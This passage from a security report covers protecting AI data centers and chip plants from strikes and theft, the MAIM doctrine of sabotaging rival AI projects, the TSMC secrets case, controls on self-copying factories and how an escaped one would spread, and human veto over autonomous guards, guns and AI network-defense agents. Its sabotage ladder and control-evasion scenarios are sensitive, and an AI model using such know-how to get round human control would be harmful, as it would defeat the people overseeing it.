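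Water carries heat in much narrower pipes, but it has to release the heat somewhere. The surrounding rock can't absorb it for long, since one day's heat would warm a million cubic meters of granite by about 20 degrees, even if it spread evenly. So the pipes have to lead to cooling towers on the surface, or to a river or the sea. Power lines also have to come in from outside, and any underground backup generators need air and an exhaust.

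Burial therefore protects the chips much better than it protects the site's ability to run them. An attacker could still stop the work by destroying the surface equipment. But an owner with spare chillers and transformers stored underground could replace the destroyed ones in weeks, without having to buy hundreds of thousands of new chips. Burial may be worth the cost to a government that mainly wants to avoid losing the hardware or its data, but it is less attractive to a company that needs uninterrupted service.

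The UAE had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus on 10 square miles in Abu Dhabi, with Stargate UAE as its first gigawatt. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that the later phases will probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials are considering building some sites underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Other likely changes include blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling.

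All of this comes from anonymous sources, and Reuters could not establish how close the plan is to final or what it would cost. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says that work is progressing as planned and that it continuously reviews the details.

### Dispersal and duplicate sites

If the owner spreads the same chips over ten sites, an attacker has to hit more targets, and each hit destroys less. But the owner must then pay for ten sets of guards, power connections and cooling systems. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026) stresses these costs and presents the redesign of the campus as a defeat for the UAE. The Iranian newspaper has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is right that small sites lose some economies of scale.

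Dispersing computers across several sites works well for answering customers' questions, because each site can run its own copy of the model. It works much less well for training, because the sites have to send each other updates, which conflicts with a strict limit on the data leaving each site.

One enemy may also threaten every site in a small country, however far apart the sites are. AWS advised its Gulf customers to move to the United States, Europe or Asia. Moving a government's data abroad may break laws on where it must be stored, and makes it subject to another country's laws. A country that wants its own AI under its own control therefore can't fully follow this advice.

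### Air defense

A private company can't normally buy a missile battery, so the owner of a data center depends on the armed forces of the country it is in. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the US National Security Council under President Biden, suggested after the strikes that building more data centers in the Middle East might mean "missile defense on data centers". The UAE's revised plan reportedly includes interceptors for drones and missiles as well as electronic jamming. Jamming works against drones that depend on a radio link or satellite navigation, and much less well against those that can find their way without either. (Automated systems can react faster than people, but the law restricts who may use them.)

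The difficulty is that a defense has to stop nearly everything. If each drone gets through independently of the others:

chance of stopping them all = (chance of stopping one)^number of drones

A defense that stops 90 percent of drones has a 59 percent chance of stopping every drone in a group of five, but only a 12 percent chance with a group of twenty. It would have to stop 99 percent of drones to have about an 80 percent chance of stopping all twenty. Real defenses may do worse against large groups, because they run out of interceptors or can't track every target at once.

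Air defense is much more useful at a site that can survive a few hits. In the example with twenty drones and a defense that stops 90 percent of them, two get through on average. Those two could shut down a site with all its chillers in one exposed row, but a site with its chillers in ten protected groups might lose a fifth of its output or less. Interceptors are scarce in a war, so a government has to decide whether to put them around a data center, an airport or a power plant that supplies a city.

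### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think that AI data centers should remain vulnerable to attack by rival states. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang made this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state with a large lead in AI might use it to dominate all others, or might lose control of its own system and endanger everyone. Fear of either outcome would give a rival reason to stop the leader's project before it finished.

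Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly serious attacks that a rival could make. It could start with espionage, move on to covert sabotage through insiders or hackers, and then launch open cyberattacks on power and cooling systems. If these failed, it could bomb the data centers or threaten something else that the other state values. Since each state knows that the others can do this, none should expect to win a race for superintelligence, and each should hold back. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

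They doubt that burying a data center would protect it. They estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and say that rivals could sabotage the construction or threaten other targets before it opened.

Hardening could provoke an early strike if a rival expects that it will soon be unable to attack. Suppose the rival estimates that striking the project would do the rival itself 100 units of harm, that facing a hostile superintelligence would do it 400, and that the project has a 30 percent chance of producing one. If the rival can safely wait and strike only when the danger becomes clear, its expected harm is 30 units. Once a bunker is about to put the project out of reach, the rival has to choose between striking now, with 100 units of harm, and doing nothing, with an expected 120, so it strikes. If it thought the chance was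 only 20 percent, the expected harm from doing nothing would be 80 units and it would hold back. Burying the project is therefore most dangerous when the rival is already very afraid of what the project might produce.

Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that deterrence by sabotage largely requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep models from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for foreign states to watch and sabotage them. On RAND's scale this would be roughly SL3, so a company that reached SL5 would weaken the deterrent. It is hard to see how anyone could deliberately hold security near SL3, especially as AI gives small groups abilities that only states used to have.

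The best-developed objection is that states may not see each other's AI progress clearly. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would probably judge each other's progress from chips and data centers, and could miss a breakthrough in methods that needs neither. They could also mistake harmless work for a dangerous project and attack it. Barnett and Scher think visibility is high for now, because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change.

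Hendrycks and colleagues rely on espionage to supply much of the missing information. They also propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems that reveal only whether a project is breaking the agreed limits. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer critics by arguing that deterrence can work without perfect information or a precise red line, and that it compares well with the alternatives. The Cold War gives some support to the first point, though a nuclear launch was far easier to recognize than a dangerous stage of AI research.

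Dispersed computing would be harder to monitor and attack. If developers learned to train frontier models across hundreds of ordinary-looking sites, no single strike would stop them. Superintelligence Strategy separately urges governments to track where advanced chips are, which would partly counter this. Tracking would not help much against a state that makes its own chips and hides them.

Attribution is a problem on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. Covert sabotage can delay a project without revealing who did it, but it can deter the victim from continuing only if the victim suspects who is responsible. If the victim blames the wrong country, it may retaliate against a bystander.

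MAIM also carries a risk of escalation. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM it must attack first, over something its rival has not yet done. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in such a world as high, though they expect MAIM to slow AI development. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on the escalation ladder in advance, so that neither side mistakes a limited attack for the start of a general war. They also want large data centers built far from cities, though they think bombing would probably be unnecessary because quieter sabotage would be enough.

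The 2026 strikes are only weak evidence for either side. They showed that a much weaker state could disable American-owned data centers for months. But Iran was already under attack, had little to gain from restraint and hit ordinary cloud facilities, apparently without trying to slow any AI project. The strikes therefore don't show whether China or the United States would risk a war by bombing the other's training site in peacetime.

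### When a data center is a lawful target

In peacetime, such a strike would almost certainly be illegal. The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other except in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Training a model is not an armed attack. A state could claim that it was defending itself against an imminent attack, but most lawyers interpret that justification narrowly, if they accept it at all.

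Once a war has begun, a second body of law determines what each side may target. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, protects every civilian object until it becomes a military objective. Under Article 52, an object becomes a military objective when it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and when destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Iran and the United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers this definition binding on all states as customary law.

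A data center that runs targeting software for an army meets the first condition, even if most of its customers are banks. The test applies to each building rather than to its owner, so Iran's list of 18 companies has no legal effect by itself. A Microsoft building that serves only hospitals doesn't become a lawful target because of Microsoft's contracts elsewhere. The attacker also has to do everything feasible to check what a target is before striking. Fars said the Bahrain attack was meant to find out what the centers did, which would be a poor defense if the translation is accurate.

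The second condition is harder to apply to cloud computing. If the army's software would automatically move to another site within seconds, destroying one building may give no definite advantage. The attacker usually can't see which building is running the software that day, or whether a backup exists.

The United States interprets the definition more broadly than most countries. The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* also counts objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, such as its main sources of export income. An enemy could use that interpretation to argue that a data center supporting a large part of the American economy is a lawful target, even if it has no military customers.

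Even a lawful target is unlawful to attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and property damage would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A hospital's loss of patient records might count if the attacker could have foreseen that patients would die as a result, but a day without card payments probably would not. Lawyers disagree about whether data is an "object". If it isn't, the permanent loss of a company's files in Bahrain might not count as civilian damage, although the destruction of the building would.

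Article 58 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires governments, as far as feasible, to keep military objectives away from civilians and civilian objects. An operator can help by running military work in separate buildings, which costs more but makes it easier to argue that the other buildings are civilian. Placing an interceptor battery beside a civilian data center undermines this separation, because the battery is itself a military objective and therefore a lawful target. The protocol gives extra protection to nuclear power plants but not to data centers.

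## Chip factories and general-purpose automated factories

A chip factory's main secret is its process knowledge, the many settings, recipes and habits that let it make billions of transistors on a piece of silicon and have nearly all of them work. It has no single file as valuable as a frontier model's weights.

If a chip goes through 1,000 manufacturing steps and each step succeeds with probability 0.999, only about 37 percent of chips will work. If each step succeeds with probability 0.9999, about 90 percent will. A rival that knew every step could still have to discard most of its chips if it performed each step slightly worse.

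The knowledge needed to get from 37 percent to 90 percent is spread across thousands of engineers, the suppliers of machines and chemicals, and the settings of the machines themselves, so nobody can copy all of it in one theft. A stolen machine would not help much either. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns. They are about the size of a bus and need spare parts, software and visits from ASML's engineers to keep working. ASML can reportedly also disable them remotely.

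A stolen fragment of process knowledge is therefore worth most to someone who already has the rest, such as a competitor or a supplier.

### The theft of TSMC's 2-nanometer secrets

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips for Nvidia, Apple and many others. A former employee set out to obtain parts of the company's 2-nanometer process, which was its newest at the time. The name "2-nanometer" refers to a generation of technology, not an actual measurement.

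Chen Li-ming worked at TSMC on increasing the share of usable chips, then joined the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary, which sells manufacturing equipment to TSMC. From August 2023, he asked former colleagues for confidential files, including details of the etching machines used in the 2-nanometer process, so that Tokyo Electron could improve its own machines and sell more.

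According to the Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *台積電洩密案／台灣東京威力行銷主管湮滅證據 獲緩刑3年定讞*, the engineers opened the files on their work laptops, and either Chen photographed the screens or they did and sent him the pictures. They did this in a TSMC meeting room, a Japanese-style pub, two engineers' homes and another TSMC plant. One of the engineers, Chen Wei-chieh, supplied files on the still newer 14-angstrom (1.4-nanometer) process. He wasn't authorized to use the database, so he logged in with colleagues' passwords without their knowing what he was doing, according to the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026).

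TSMC noticed irregularities and reported them to the authorities on July 8, 2025, and prosecutors detained three suspects later that month, according to Taipei Times' *Offenders sentenced up to 10 years for spying on TSMC* (2026). A court convicted all the defendants on April 27, 2026. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* reports that the Supreme Court rejected two appeals in July. The last conviction became final in November.

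| Defendant | Role | Final sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Former TSMC engineer at Tokyo Electron | 10 years |
| Chen Wei-chieh | TSMC engineer who used colleagues' passwords | 6 years |
| Wu Ping-chun | TSMC engineer | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping | TSMC engineer | 2 years |
| Lu Yi-yin | Tokyo Electron manager who deleted the photographs | 10 months, suspended |
| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Employer that failed to supervise Chen Li-ming | Fine of NT$150 million ($4.8 million), suspended if it pays TSMC and the treasury the same total |

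*Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (Chan, 2026) reports that the judge found Chen Li-ming mainly wanted to do better at his job. Tokyo Electron stressed that neither the court nor its own investigation had found that it organized the theft, but investigators found TSMC secrets in the company's cloud storage.

A limit on outgoing data would not have stopped this theft, because a photograph of a screen never crosses the company's network. TSMC's access records would also have listed the wrong people, because the thieves used borrowed passwords. Keeping laptops on site and phones out of the rooms where laptops are used would have made the photography much harder, though engineers who keep a factory running at all hours have good reasons to take a laptop home. If logging in had also required a fingerprint or a personal hardware key, a borrowed password alone would not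 have been enough. TSMC caught the thieves, but only after almost two years.

Long prison sentences probably deter someone who would steal secrets to get a promotion. They are less effective against a foreign government, which risks only its recruit's freedom. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents for China. The prosecutors say the case grew out of an investigation into a spy network linked to the Chinese military.

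Suppliers are a lasting weak point because a chip factory can't operate without them. They need to know something about a process to build machines for it, and friendships between their staff and the factory's make it easy for suppliers to ask for more. In November 2026, about seven months after the verdict, TSMC gave Tokyo Electron an award for its support of mass production, according to People News' *台積電供應商大洗牌 和碩、矽品、漢唐新入榜*. By then, Tokyo Electron had settled with TSMC and improved its controls. TSMC may also have had little choice but to keep working with it, since few companies make machines good enough for TSMC's newest plants.

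### The 2018 malware outage

On the evening of August 3, 2018, a computer worm (malicious software that spreads by itself) disrupted production at TSMC's plants in Taiwan. The *Taipei Times* reported that it was a variant of WannaCry, which had infected computers around the world the year before. TSMC had connected a new machine to its private network without first scanning it in isolation, and the worm spread over that network to other plants.

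By the afternoon of August 5, about 80 percent of the affected machines were working again, according to TSMC (2018). The rest were back by August 6, three days after the outbreak. TSMC first expected the incident to reduce the quarter's revenue by 3 percent, then lowered its estimate to 2 percent, or about $170 million. In its annual report, TSMC recorded a loss of NT$2.6 billion, about $84 million at the year-end exchange rate. The revenue estimates were probably higher because they included shipments that were only late.

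TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that nobody had attacked the company and that the cause was entirely a failure to follow procedure. There was no ransom demand, and the worm encrypted none of TSMC's data. It still disrupted the world's largest contract chipmaker for three days. A deliberate attacker could have tried to change the machines' settings and hide the changes, as Stuxnet did at Natanz. Those changes would have taken much longer to find and repair.

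Keeping the network private did not help, because the worm arrived inside a new machine. Microsoft had released a fix in March 2017 for the flaw that WannaCry used, but TSMC had tens of thousands of production machines, and Wei said it was difficult to keep all those running Windows 7 up to date. Updating a machine requires help from its supplier and has to wait until the machine is idle, because the factory loses output whenever it stops one.

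Wei promised a system that would physically block any unverified machine from joining the network. This would protect against the same mistake, but a machine can pass the check and still carry malware the check doesn't recognize. Separating the plants' networks from each other would limit the damage in that case.

Five months later, in January 2019, TSMC discovered that a bad batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid used to print patterns on silicon, had contaminated wafers at one plant. The contamination involved no computers, but TSMC expected it to cost NT$6.1 billion, more than twice as much as the worm.

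That also appears to have been an accident, but a saboteur could do similar damage through a supplier. In the example with 1,000 steps, suppose a slightly impure chemical lowers the success rate of just ten steps from 0.9999 to 0.99. The share of working chips would fall from 90 percent to about 82 percent. Engineers might spend weeks on such a problem without suspecting sabotage. A factory can test each delivery before using it, keep samples, and feed different production lines from different batches. If only one line then gets worse, engineers can start by checking the batch it used.

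### Dependence on Taiwan

TSMC's 2-nanometer chips went into mass production in late 2025 and are the most advanced in the world, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán impone penas de hasta 10 años de cárcel* (2026). The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that in 2019 Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity for chips below 10 nanometers and South Korea had the rest. Taiwan's share has probably fallen because TSMC now also makes advanced chips in Arizona and its competitors have built new plants, but nobody could quickly replace Taiwan's output.

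An attack on one data center mainly hurts its owner and its customers. If Taiwan's chip plants stopped, nearly every frontier AI company would lose its main source of new chips at the same time. If plants elsewhere had been making a tenth of the world's supply and doubled their output in two years, the world would still have only a fifth of its previous supply.

The effect on AI would be gradual, because existing data centers would keep running. A site with 100,000 chips that lost 500 a month and couldn't replace them would lose 6 percent of its chips in a year. But companies would have to stop expanding, and whoever already owned the most chips would keep that lead.

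China claims Taiwan as its own territory and has not ruled out using force to take it. It might be able to shut down Taiwan's chip plants without hitting them. The plants depend on imported fuel, chemicals and spare parts, so a blockade could slow or stop them. A missile landing nearby might also stop them, because their machines are sensitive to vibration and power cuts. China would lose chips too, which gives it a reason for restraint, but that reason weakens as other governments restrict its access to the best chips and as it makes more of its own.

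The obvious remedy is to build plants in other countries, as TSMC is doing in the United States and Japan. But each new plant needs engineers who know the process and suppliers who can maintain its machines. A country that wants chip production to survive a war therefore has to share the secrets with more people in more places. Taiwan's government tries to limit this sharing with its National Security Act, which it used against Chen Li-ming. The act treats processes more advanced than 14 nanometers as key national technology.

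### Factories that could make almost anything

With the right design and materials, a general-purpose automated factory might make weapons or a copy of itself. No such factory exists.

Robots have helped to build other robots for decades, and companies want them to do more of the work. In March 2025 Figure, an American robot maker, announced a plant meant to produce up to 12,000 humanoid robots a year and said it planned to use its own robots in the assembly. That summer, engineers at Columbia University demonstrated small robots made of identical magnetic bars that could grow by attaching more bars to themselves. Figure's plant and the Columbia robots are both a long way from a factory that can copy itself, because the plant depends on chips and many other parts made elsewhere, and people made the bars.

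A factory that makes 95 percent of its own parts can copy itself only as fast as the other 5 percent arrive. Advanced chips would probably be among the last parts it could make, since making them would require the equivalent of a TSMC plant inside the factory. Whoever controls the chip supply could therefore limit a robot factory's growth long after robots can do everything else.

### Drexler's sealed laboratory

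The engineer K. Eric Drexler was working on how to control such factories in the 1980s, although the ones he imagined were very small. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he described assemblers, machines that would build things, including more assemblers, by placing molecules one at a time. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that fundamental physical principles made assemblers impossible. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, a review of Drexler's 1992 technical book on the subject, discusses the common criticism that experiments have made very little progress since. It adds that the theory of computers and rockets also came decades before working versions. Drexler's ideas about control would apply to any factory that can copy itself, whether or not assemblers are possible.

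Drexler proposed a tiny sealed laboratory that only information can leave, so that researchers could build even dangerous devices without letting them out. The Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, says that a wall one centimeter thick is to a device a thousandth of a millimeter across what a wall several kilometers thick is to a person. The laboratory would also be so small that a small spark could destroy everything inside. A researcher in Texas could run experiments in a laboratory in Maine and see the results remotely.

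Unlike an enclave for model weights, Drexler's sealed laboratory lets information out, and that information may include the complete design of a weapon. The design does little harm if nobody outside has a machine that can build from it, so the laboratory only works if every factory outside it is restricted.

Drexler therefore combined it with "limited assemblers", which would make only products that regulators had approved. The Foresight Institute adds that neither these machines nor their products would be able to copy themselves. It assumed that someone would eventually escape the rules and build new weapons. The rules were meant to give people time to develop defenses.

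### The restricted factory

Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, described a possible restricted factory in more detail. They imagined a machine the size of a microwave oven that could sit in any home and make a wide range of strong, light products. They wanted it to be widely available because people who couldn't get one legally would turn to a black market or develop their own. They thought a second, independent project would be easier than the original and far more dangerous.

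The simplest version would contain a fixed list of safe designs and have no way to add others. Phoenix and Treder thought this fairly reliable but not very useful, and worried that someone might take the machine apart and reprogram the list.

The preferred design was a factory connected to a central controller. The factory would need the controller's permission before making anything, and it would accept only designs that carried the controller's cryptographic signature. A design could have conditions attached, such as allowing only doctors to order certain medical tools. The factory would report its location and any attempt to open it. The controller could disable every factory of a given model if someone found a flaw, and a factory could be built to shut down permanently if it lost its connection.

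Inventors could still create new products from ready-made blocks about 1,000 atoms wide, each perhaps containing a tiny motor or computer. None of these blocks could do the molecular work needed to build another factory. Software could automatically check many designs, including how much energy they stored, and people would examine the risky ones.

The factory could also make copies of itself. Phoenix and Treder thought this safe because every copy would have the same restrictions.

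### What approval can stop

If the restrictions work, a person with a factory at home can't use it to make a weapon from downloaded plans. The controller also has a record of what each factory has made, which helps investigators. This is better control than exists over ordinary workshop tools such as lathes, which can cut gun parts as easily as door handles.

Approval works less well against products that are harmless until combined. Someone could order a hundred approved delivery drones, buy explosives elsewhere and put the two together by hand. Phoenix and Treder accept that some approved products, such as cars and knives, will be dangerous, and want to regulate them much as governments do now. But a factory that can make any quantity of an approved product increases a modest danger, so the controller would have to limit quantities as well as designs.

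Reviewers will also make mistakes. Suppose inventors submit a million designs a year, 100 of them are dangerous in ways that are hard to see, and the reviewers catch 99 percent of those. One dangerous design a year would then be available to every factory. The controller could withdraw the design once someone noticed the danger, but couldn't take back the products that people had already made.

### If one factory escapes control

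Phoenix and Treder recognize that the worst failure would be someone finding a way around the restrictions, because that person could build an unrestricted factory and give copies of it to others. The copies would have no connection to the controller, so the controller couldn't disable them.

How quickly self-copying factories could get out of control depends on how long each copy takes. Phoenix and Treder cite Drexler's estimate that a tabletop factory could duplicate itself in one hour. If every factory did so each hour, one factory would become 1,024 after 10 hours and almost 17 million after a day.

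That could not happen in practice, because the factories would run out of supplies. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote Drexler's own reminder that assemblers need materials, energy and instructions. Suppose each copy takes 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity and the thief has a building with a 10-megawatt supply, enough to make 100 copies an hour:

| Hours since the first factory escaped control | Factories, with unlimited power | Factories, with 10 megawatts |
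|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 7 | 128 | 128 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 628 |
| 24 | 16.8 million | 1,828 |

The power limit helps enormously after the first night but hardly at all in the first hours. Even if the factory reported the tampering at once, police who arrived three hours later would have to find eight factories. After seven hours they would have to find 128, and the thief might already have sent some of them to buildings with their own power supplies. A large robot factory that needed a year to copy itself would give the police far more time.

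The plan to put a factory in every home also creates more opportunities to breach a factory's restrictions. If there are 100 million factories, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of being breached per year, the chance of at least one breach in a given year is about 10 percent. If the individual risk is one in 100 million, the chance rises to 63 percent. These figures assume that breaches are independent, but a method that worked on one factory would probably work on every other factory of the same model.

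Phoenix and Treder thought existing technology could make the control system "virtually unbreakable". They cited the cryptography in smart cards and mobile phones, as well as copy protection for digital media. The last example weakens their case, because hackers had broken the copy protection on DVDs in 1999. Breaking a factory's restrictions could do more harm than copying films, because it could let people make weapons.

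A safer design would make it physically impossible for a factory to copy itself, instead of forbidding this in software. The factory could lack the tools to make one essential component, which would come only from a few guarded plants. A thief who broke the software could misuse that factory but couldn't build more, unless he could use it to make the missing tools. Phoenix and Drexler wrote in 2004 that highly productive factories don't need autonomous machines that copy themselves (quoted in Freitas 2006, *Molecular Manufacturing*). The drawback of leaving out the tools is that production capacity would grow more slowly and everyone would depend on the plants that make the component.

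Restricting existing factories doesn't stop a state from developing an unrestricted one. Freitas, who supports the technology, accepts that building a safe version doesn't stop others from building a dangerous one. He proposes banning the most dangerous types, watching for violations and preparing defenses. He opposes a complete ban because he expects it to fail and to slow down the responsible groups that would otherwise develop the defenses. His argument depends on defenses being ready in time. If an attack spreads in hours and a defense takes months to build, a small lead for responsible developers may not be enough.

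### Dependence on the central authority

The restricted factory protects its users from each other by making all of them depend on the authority that approves designs. A thief who copied the authority's signing key could make any design look approved, and every factory in the world would build it. The thief wouldn't have to open any machines. The authority could also misuse this power.

An ordinary technical failure could be almost as harmful. In the strictest version, a factory permanently disables itself if it loses its connection. This stops a thief from working on a stolen factory in private, but a cut cable could also disable an honest user's factory, and a long outage at the central controller could disable all of them. If people relied on these factories for food equipment, medicines and spare parts, an attacker could cut off those supplies by taking that one computer system offline.

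A temporary shutdown would be less dangerous for users, and delaying it by a few days would let them get through a short outage. But the delay would also give a thief those days with a working, unsupervised factory, and even one day would be too long if the factory could copy itself in an hour.

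## Autonomous guards, weapons and cyber defense

Drones and network intruders can do damage before a guard can respond to an alarm, so owners of important sites are automating some surveillance, decisions and responses. How independently a machine should act depends mainly on the consequences of a mistake.

### Three degrees of autonomy

Military writers describe three degrees of autonomy by the person's role. At the lowest, the person is "in the loop" and decides each action, which the machine then carries out. At the middle degree, the person is "on the loop", and the machine acts on its own unless the person vetoes the action in time. At the highest, the person is "out of the loop", and the machine acts without human involvement.

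These degrees apply to single actions, not to whole machines. The same camera tower might follow a moving figure without human involvement, sound a siren unless a guard cancels it within ten seconds, and unlock a gate only when a guard presses a button.

A guard can lose the ability to veto a machine's actions even if no one changes a setting. Ten seconds may be enough for a guard watching one screen to cancel an action, but if the same guard has twelve screens and two seconds, the machine is in effect acting without human control.

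### Patrol robots and cameras

In 2010 the nuclear test site in Nevada had three patrol robots, each roughly a camera on a miniature Hummer. According to Route Fifty's *Robots guard nuclear test site* (2010), they drove random routes autonomously and sent live video to a control center, but relied on an operator to take over if they came across anything suspicious. The operator spoke to the intruder through the robot's loudspeaker and could steer the robot manually.

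Newer equipment can do more of the assessment. Yadav, Prescott and colleagues (2019), in *Current Challenges, Constraints and Recommendations for Reducing Cost of Physical Security*, describe software that uses camera images to determine whether an intruder is a person or an animal, and whether a person is armed. They also describe drones powered through a cable, which can hover up to 200 feet above a site indefinitely.

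Yadav and colleagues, writing for a US government program to keep nuclear plants affordable, say a well-chosen and well-maintained fence sensor usually detects more than 95 percent of intruders. There appears to be no public, independent detection rate for patrol robots.

### Counter-drone systems

No single sensor detects every drone. In *Drone Threat to Data Centers*, Ernst, an energy specialist at a drone trade publication, compares the main types:

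| Sensor | What it detects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remote ID receiver | The identification signal that law-abiding drones broadcast | Misses drones that don't broadcast, including many of the most dangerous |
| Radar | Drones that send no signals, in most weather | Needs a clear line of sight and tuning for each site |
| Ordinary and infrared cameras | What the drone is and what it carries | Bad weather and blocked views |
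| Microphones | The sound of the motors | Noisy surroundings, such as a data center's cooling fans |

Software can combine these sensors and track a drone on its own. The system may then jam the drone's radio link, feed it false navigation signals, catch it in a net fired from another drone or shoot it down. Yadav and colleagues write that jamming satellite navigation near a site doesn't affect legitimate users because the signals cover a small area. That seems optimistic for a site near an airport or a busy road.

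A computer could trigger any of these responses without human approval, so the limits on autonomy are more legal than technical. Reliable performance figures are scarce. Ernst advises buyers to demand data from comparable facilities and to test the equipment on their own site, because they learn little from a demonstration the seller controls.

### Remotely operated weapons

Remotely operated weapons at American nuclear sites are the best-documented precedent for arming a machine. Y-12, the uranium site in Tennessee, was the first in the nuclear weapons complex to get them. Sandia National Laboratories' *Remotely controlled guns guarding Y-12 high-security sites* describes electric motors that aim an automatic or semi-automatic rifle while a guard watches through cameras and scopes. The guard uses a joystick and can be up to a mile away, according to American City & County's *Remote Weapons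 System Deployed At Oak Ridge Nuclear Plant*. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons sites, also planned heavier .50-caliber versions for a facility in Nevada, according to an archived NNSA page.

Sandia says the guns are nearly as accurate as the best human snipers, and sometimes more accurate, because they don't tire, tremble or flinch. In many of its computer simulations, the guns delayed attackers and gave human guards a better chance of stopping them. Sandia helped develop the system and gives no hit rates, so these claims are hard to check.

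The Department of Energy's *Safety Functions and Other Features of Remotely Operated Weapon Systems (ROWS)* (2008) states that remotely operated guns "must not fire except upon command of a human operator". The stated main purpose of its safety design is to prevent accidental firing. The operator must give three separate commands, to enable, arm and fire the gun, and at least one of them must close its own hard-wired circuit near the trigger.

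According to the standard, three independent commands bring the chance of simultaneous failure below one in a million. That follows if each command fails less than 1 percent of the time:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, so the standard forbids any design in which a single fault could imitate two of the three commands.

A sensor may automatically turn a remotely operated gun toward a suspected intruder, but the safeties must stay on while the gun moves. Several guns may cover the same target, but the operator must decide separately whether to fire on each person. Physical stops keep the barrel from turning toward places where a shot would endanger others. If the gun loses power or its connection to the operator, it must go into a safe state and stay there when the connection returns.

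Sandia adds that a guard in a control room can better decide whether to shoot because the guard is not under fire. Yadav and colleagues mention concern about harm to bystanders, which matters more at a civilian plant than on a battlefield. Sandia also says two people must operate the Y-12 system, though the standard makes two-person control optional.

The standard is voluntary unless an order or contract makes it binding. *RevCom*, a Department of Energy notice, announces a revision of the standard to reflect changes in technology since 2008.

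Commercial nuclear plants are now moving toward remotely operated weapons to save money. Security makes up about a tenth of a plant's operating and maintenance costs, according to Yadav and colleagues, and one operator can cover several distant points with these weapons. A program at Idaho National Laboratory aims to help install them at one or more plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposed 2026 rules are also meant to leave more room for new technology. They would drop the minimum of ten armed responders, which could give owners a reason to replace some guards with remotely operated weapons.

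### AI agents that defend networks

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to work on a task over many steps. A defensive agent searches records of logins, network traffic and running programs for unusual activity, such as an engineer's account copying 100 gigabytes at three in the morning. It can then block the connection, lock the account or disconnect a computer from the network.

Ordinary security software, such as antivirus programs, has long isolated suspicious files without asking anyone. An AI agent can also investigate, for example by tracing a strange login through several systems to work out what the intruder reached. An owner might let the agent isolate one laptop immediately, give staff a minute to veto the isolation of a server, and require a person's approval to shut down a whole network.

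Companies that sell such systems publish success rates from their own tests, but these are weak evidence of how well the systems would stop a state intruder who has studied the defense. Owners also cannot count the intrusions that nobody noticed. The 2026 break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic were a realistic test, and whatever automatic defenses the two companies were using did not keep small outside teams out of their internal systems.

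### The false-alarm problem

Suppose a site's sensors register 10,000 movements a day, nearly all of them employees, trucks, animals and blowing branches. The software wrongly labels 0.1 percent of them as hostile:

10,000 × 0.001 = 10 false alarms a day

10 × 365 × 10 = 36,500 false alarms in ten years

If the site has one real intrusion in those ten years, only about one alarm in 36,500 is genuine, even though the software correctly ignores 99.9 percent of harmless movements.

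What this costs depends on the response:

| Automatic response to each alarm | Cost of 36,500 false alarms |
|---|---|
| Turn a camera and a light toward the spot | Almost nothing |
| Isolate one server for 10 minutes | About 6,100 server-hours, spread over thousands of servers |
| Pause the whole data center for 10 minutes | About 253 days of lost output |
| Shoot | Up to 36,500 shootings of harmless people, animals or objects |

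A response can be automatic if it is easy to reverse and affects only a small part of the site. Automatically pausing the whole site would also be reversible, but it would reduce the site's output by nearly 7 percent, and an enemy could sabotage the site just by setting off the alarm.

Testing cannot practically show that an autonomous gun is reliable enough to use lethal force at this site. To make no more than one wrongful shooting likely in ten years, the gun would have to be wrong less than once in 36.5 million detections. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 110 million detections without a single error, which is 30 years of data from this site.

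Having a guard check every alarm helps a great deal but isn't enough alone. If the guard wrongly confirms one false alarm in a thousand, the site would still have about 36 wrongful decisions to shoot in ten years. Guards need other steps between the alarm and the shot, such as a challenge over a loudspeaker, a warning and time to surrender. Requiring two sensors to agree is also of limited help, because an employee who takes a wrong turn at night would set off both.

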